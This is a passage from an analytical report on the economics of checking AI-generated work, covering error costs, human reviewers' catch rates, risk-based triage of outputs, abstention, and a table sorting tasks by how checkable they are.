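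Checking is also worth more when an output is used many times. If a mistake in a model-written payroll tax formula costs $5 on each of 100,000 payslips, the total loss is $500,000. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a check that catches 80% of mistakes is worth $400. The company can afford to have a specialist spend an hour or two on the formula, though checking every payslip would be a waste. The loss L should also include losses to customers and other outsiders, or the company will stop checking too soon.

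A systematic error costs more the later it is discovered, because it keeps happening. Suppose a blind spot spoils one invoice in 1,000, which is one a day at 1,000 invoices a day. Checking every invoice isn't worth the cost. But a clerk who checks 30 random invoices a day, and catches 80% of the errors in them, will find the problem after 42 days on average. By then the errors will have cost about $21,000 and the checks about $2,500. If nobody would otherwise notice for a year, the errors would cost $182,500. Checking a sample is worth the cost because catching one error can reveal the cause of all the others, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

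### How reliable a system has to be

Published requirements allow error rates that differ by several orders of magnitude. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because they depend on reliability and their results are hard to verify. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where the stakes are high. Neither source derives its figures from costs, but we can use the checking rule to work out what losses would justify them.

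| Success rate | Failures per million tasks | Loss per error below which a $2 check isn't worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20,000 | $125 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $2,500 |
| 99.999% | 10 | $250,000 |

These losses assume a cheap check that catches 80% of errors. If verifying a result takes $100 of an expert's time, the figure in the first row rises to $6,250. A 98% success rate can therefore be enough to skip checking even fairly valuable work, if that work is expensive to verify.

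Aviation's target, which Rabanser and colleagues also cite, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It doesn't belong in the table because it covers only catastrophic failures and is an hourly rate. An agent that completes one task a minute with 99.999% success fails about once every 1,700 hours, about 600,000 times as often as the aviation target allows. Most of those failures would not be catastrophic, so the comparison is of little use until someone measures how severe they are.

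Even the 98% level restricts agents to short tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 98% horizon is between 2 and 21 minutes, depending on the success curve. Kwa also warns that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve the work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex. In the checking rule, L would then rise as e falls.

### How many errors people catch

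*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But the 80% catch rate in the invoice example may be too optimistic.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, a catch rate of only 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

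How much human checking helps depends on the kind of error. State of AI's *AI Output Quality Governance* describes a 2025 experiment at the University of Mannheim in which 2,784 people reviewed data that an AI had extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of conceptual ones, such as applying the wrong rule. If better models mainly stop making the obvious errors, people will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

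Noticing an error doesn't always lead to a correction. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, not much more than the 17% when it was right.

A wrong suggestion can mislead even experts who would otherwise have got the answer right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

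Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking systems, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those notes, so the checkers had good reason to stay alert. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, and the cardiologists overseeing it caught most of them. Expertise alone doesn't explain why the cardiologists did better, because the doctors in Biro's experiment were also specialists reviewing work in their own field.

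The catch rate can reverse the decision about checking invoices. At an error rate of 1%, a clerk who catches only 30% of errors prevents an average loss of $1.50 per check, which is less than the $2 the check costs. Checking isn't worthwhile, but the model's errors still cost $5 per invoice, so the office also has to decide whether to use the model at all. If a person can do the whole job for $7 per invoice, including the cost of their own mistakes, the unchecked model is cheaper at 1% errors. At 3% errors, the model costs $15 per invoice without checks and $12.50 with them, so the person should do the job.

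Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that editing AI-drafted replies often takes more work than the drafts save.

### Do people catch fewer errors as errors grow rare?

Research suggests that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. The blogger Voss describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched the same images for targets that were sometimes common and sometimes rare. They missed about 7% of the common targets but at least 30% of the rare ones, even when Wolfe warned them about the effect.

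*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, although they knew how common the cells were. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, just as voting makes a model's systematic errors worse.

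Neither experiment involved AI errors, and a target in every tenth image is far more common than errors are at the later nines. None of these studies measured how the catch rate changes as a model's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. Practitioners expect the catch rate to fall. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says of people who check a system that is never wrong, "your brain will tune out". Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* argues that employers must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer, so c may rise while d falls.

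If the catch rate does fall, the checked work improves less than the model does. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the clerk's catch rate drops from 80% to 50% as a result. Errors in the checked work fall from 2% to 0.5%, a fourfold improvement instead of a tenfold one. The office may not notice, because a less attentive clerk also records fewer errors, which makes the model look better than it is.

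One remedy is to plant errors. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on a medical labelling platform that mixes unlabelled images with already labelled ones. Images of cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. Raising their share of the labelled images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, as did asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. An office could similarly add faulty invoices to a clerk's pile, as long as it removes them before anyone pays them. This would also let the office measure d directly.

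### Checking only part of the work

An office doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. If a program can rank outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, people can review the riskiest ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a simple identity for the error rate in the rest:

residual risk = base error × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share reviewed).

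The error rate among unreviewed outputs is the number of errors left in them divided by the number of unreviewed outputs. If people review a random 20% of outputs, they see about 20% of the errors, so the error rate in the rest stays about the same. That rate falls only if the ranking used to select outputs for review puts more than 20% of the errors in the reviewed 20%.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. An estimated 2.9% of the translations contained a major error, such as a reversed meaning. To triage the translations, the first ranking combined how unusual the original passage was, how far the translation differed from those of the other two models, and a computed distance between the passage and its translation. A refined ranking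 dropped the computed distance and gave most weight to how unusual the passage was.

| How to choose the 20% to review | Share of major errors in it | Major errors in the other 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 2.9% |
| First ranking | 40.0% | 2.2% |
| Refined ranking | 60.6% | 1.4% |
| Refined ranking, tested on new passages | 54.9% | 1.6% |

Using the first ranking to choose a fifth of the translations for review therefore lowers the error rate in the rest by only a quarter. These figures also assume that reviewers correct every error in the translations they check. If they catch 30% of those errors, as Biro's doctors did, they remove only 12% of all major errors.

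Metzger got better results by asking three stronger models to score each translation. The riskiest 20% by this score contained 94.7% of the major errors in a sample of 3,000 translations. If that held for all the translations, the error rate in the other 80% would be about 0.2%. But the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, and the sample included extra high-risk passages. When Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled a separate selection of 500, the riskiest 20% contained 73.6% of the major errors, which would leave an error rate of about 1% in the other 80%. When models from the same class as the translators scored the translations, the share of major errors in the riskiest 20% dropped to 56.0%.

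Ranking may also help reviewers stay alert, because they see errors more often. Under the refined ranking, 8.9% of the reviewed translations contained a major error, about three times the overall rate.

A system's ability to rank its own errors can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy. For both to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

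Gulati and Wunder tried to improve the ranking by reading a model's internal activity while it judged an answer. When people could review only 5% of answers, this method found a median of 7.4 percentage points more of the errors than the model's stated judgement did, with a range of 1.3 to 22.5. They tested fairly small open models on mathematics problems, and the method worked less well on a problem set it had not been trained on, so an office should test any ranking on its own work.

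In such a system, d is the share of errors the AI flags multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer corrects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits in which an AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and a reviewer corrects 80% of those, so together they fix 64%. If either rate falls to 60%, the total drops to 48%. At 48%, 17 jurisdictions in the simulation reach their error target if people review only what the AI flags, and 24 or 25 reach it if people also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed.

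Estimates of how much work needs no review can also mislead. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of a model's checks on application forms needed no human intervention. That 76% includes checks the model got obviously wrong, and the researchers calculated it after they knew which checks were right. To save 76% of the work, an office would have to identify those checks in advance.

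### When a system declines to answer

A system can also choose its own cases for review by abstaining when it is unsure. This works only if something distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for such a signal in the small on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. They took 3,019 short answers in which the model claimed at least 80% confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would pick the right one 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

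Asking the model each factual question five times worked better. Pandey and colleagues had the system abstain when the five answers disagreed too much. Accuracy rose from 43% on all questions to 83% on the ones it answered, but it answered only 28% of them. Per 100 questions, it gave about 5 wrong answers instead of 57, and about 23 right ones instead of 43. The test used only 103 questions and a weak model. A frontier model would probably have to abstain much less. With any model, the method removes mainly random errors, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gives answers that agree.

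A program that passes cases to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold can meet its error target on average and miss it for one group. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested a simple program that sorts news articles in 16 languages, with a single threshold set so that it would wrongly label at most 10% of them. The program met the target overall, but when it labelled Somali articles without human help, it was right only 79.5% of the time. A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4% and increased the share of Somali articles that went to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%. Setting a threshold took only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. The program was not a language model, but an office could make the same mistake by using one threshold for both domestic and foreign invoices.

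### Sorting tasks

Apart from how much harm an error would do and whether someone can undo it, the most important feature of a task is whether a reliable automatic check exists. AI reviewers are improving, but they tend to miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms.

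*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of medical notes. Given a correct note and a flawed version, the judges scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Having a model list every fact from the consultation and look for each one in the note helped, but this still flagged only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact. Biro's doctors, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors, so when a person and an AI share the checking, the person should concentrate on what might be missing.

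The table applies the rule to eight kinds of work. The 0.5% threshold for invoices comes from the earlier example, and the other entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Cost of an error | Can someone undo it? | Automatic check | If the error rate keeps falling | If it reaches a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email, tagging internal documents | Low | Yes | Rarely worth building | Little changes, since checking each item already costs too much | Little changes |
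| Invoices below a payment cap | About $500 | Usually | Partial: a program can check totals and order numbers | Below 0.5%, the office can check a small random sample instead of every invoice | Above 0.5%, a clerk keeps checking, unless the office can pick out the kinds of invoice that fail |
| Software changes | Medium | Usually, if someone notices soon | Partial: tests | More changes can go live without review, but the tests catch a smaller share of the remaining errors | People keep reviewing changes that the tests cover poorly |
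| Proofs and programs with machine-checked proofs | Any | Rarely necessary | Nearly complete, once a person has checked the formal statement | Finding a valid proof costs less | Little changes, because the checker rejects the failures |
| Translations, contracts and long reports | Medium to high, often discovered late | Partly | Weak, especially for omissions | People can review a smaller share, starting with the riskiest | People keep reviewing, and a better ranking helps more than extra compute |
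| Formulas and templates that many people use | Small per use, large in total | Partly | Partial: worked examples | One careful check is still worthwhile at very low error rates | The same check is worth more |
| Prescriptions and medical advice | High | Often not | Weak: a program can block listed drugs and doses | Unchecked use can expand one kind of case at a time, after thousands of correct cases of each | Doctors keep checking, though access to patients' records might remove part of the floor |
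| Control of aircraft and reactors | Catastrophic | No | A simple, separate safety system | The safety system stays, because no practical test can show that the error rate is low enough | The safety system stays, and designers must assume that the model will sometimes fail |
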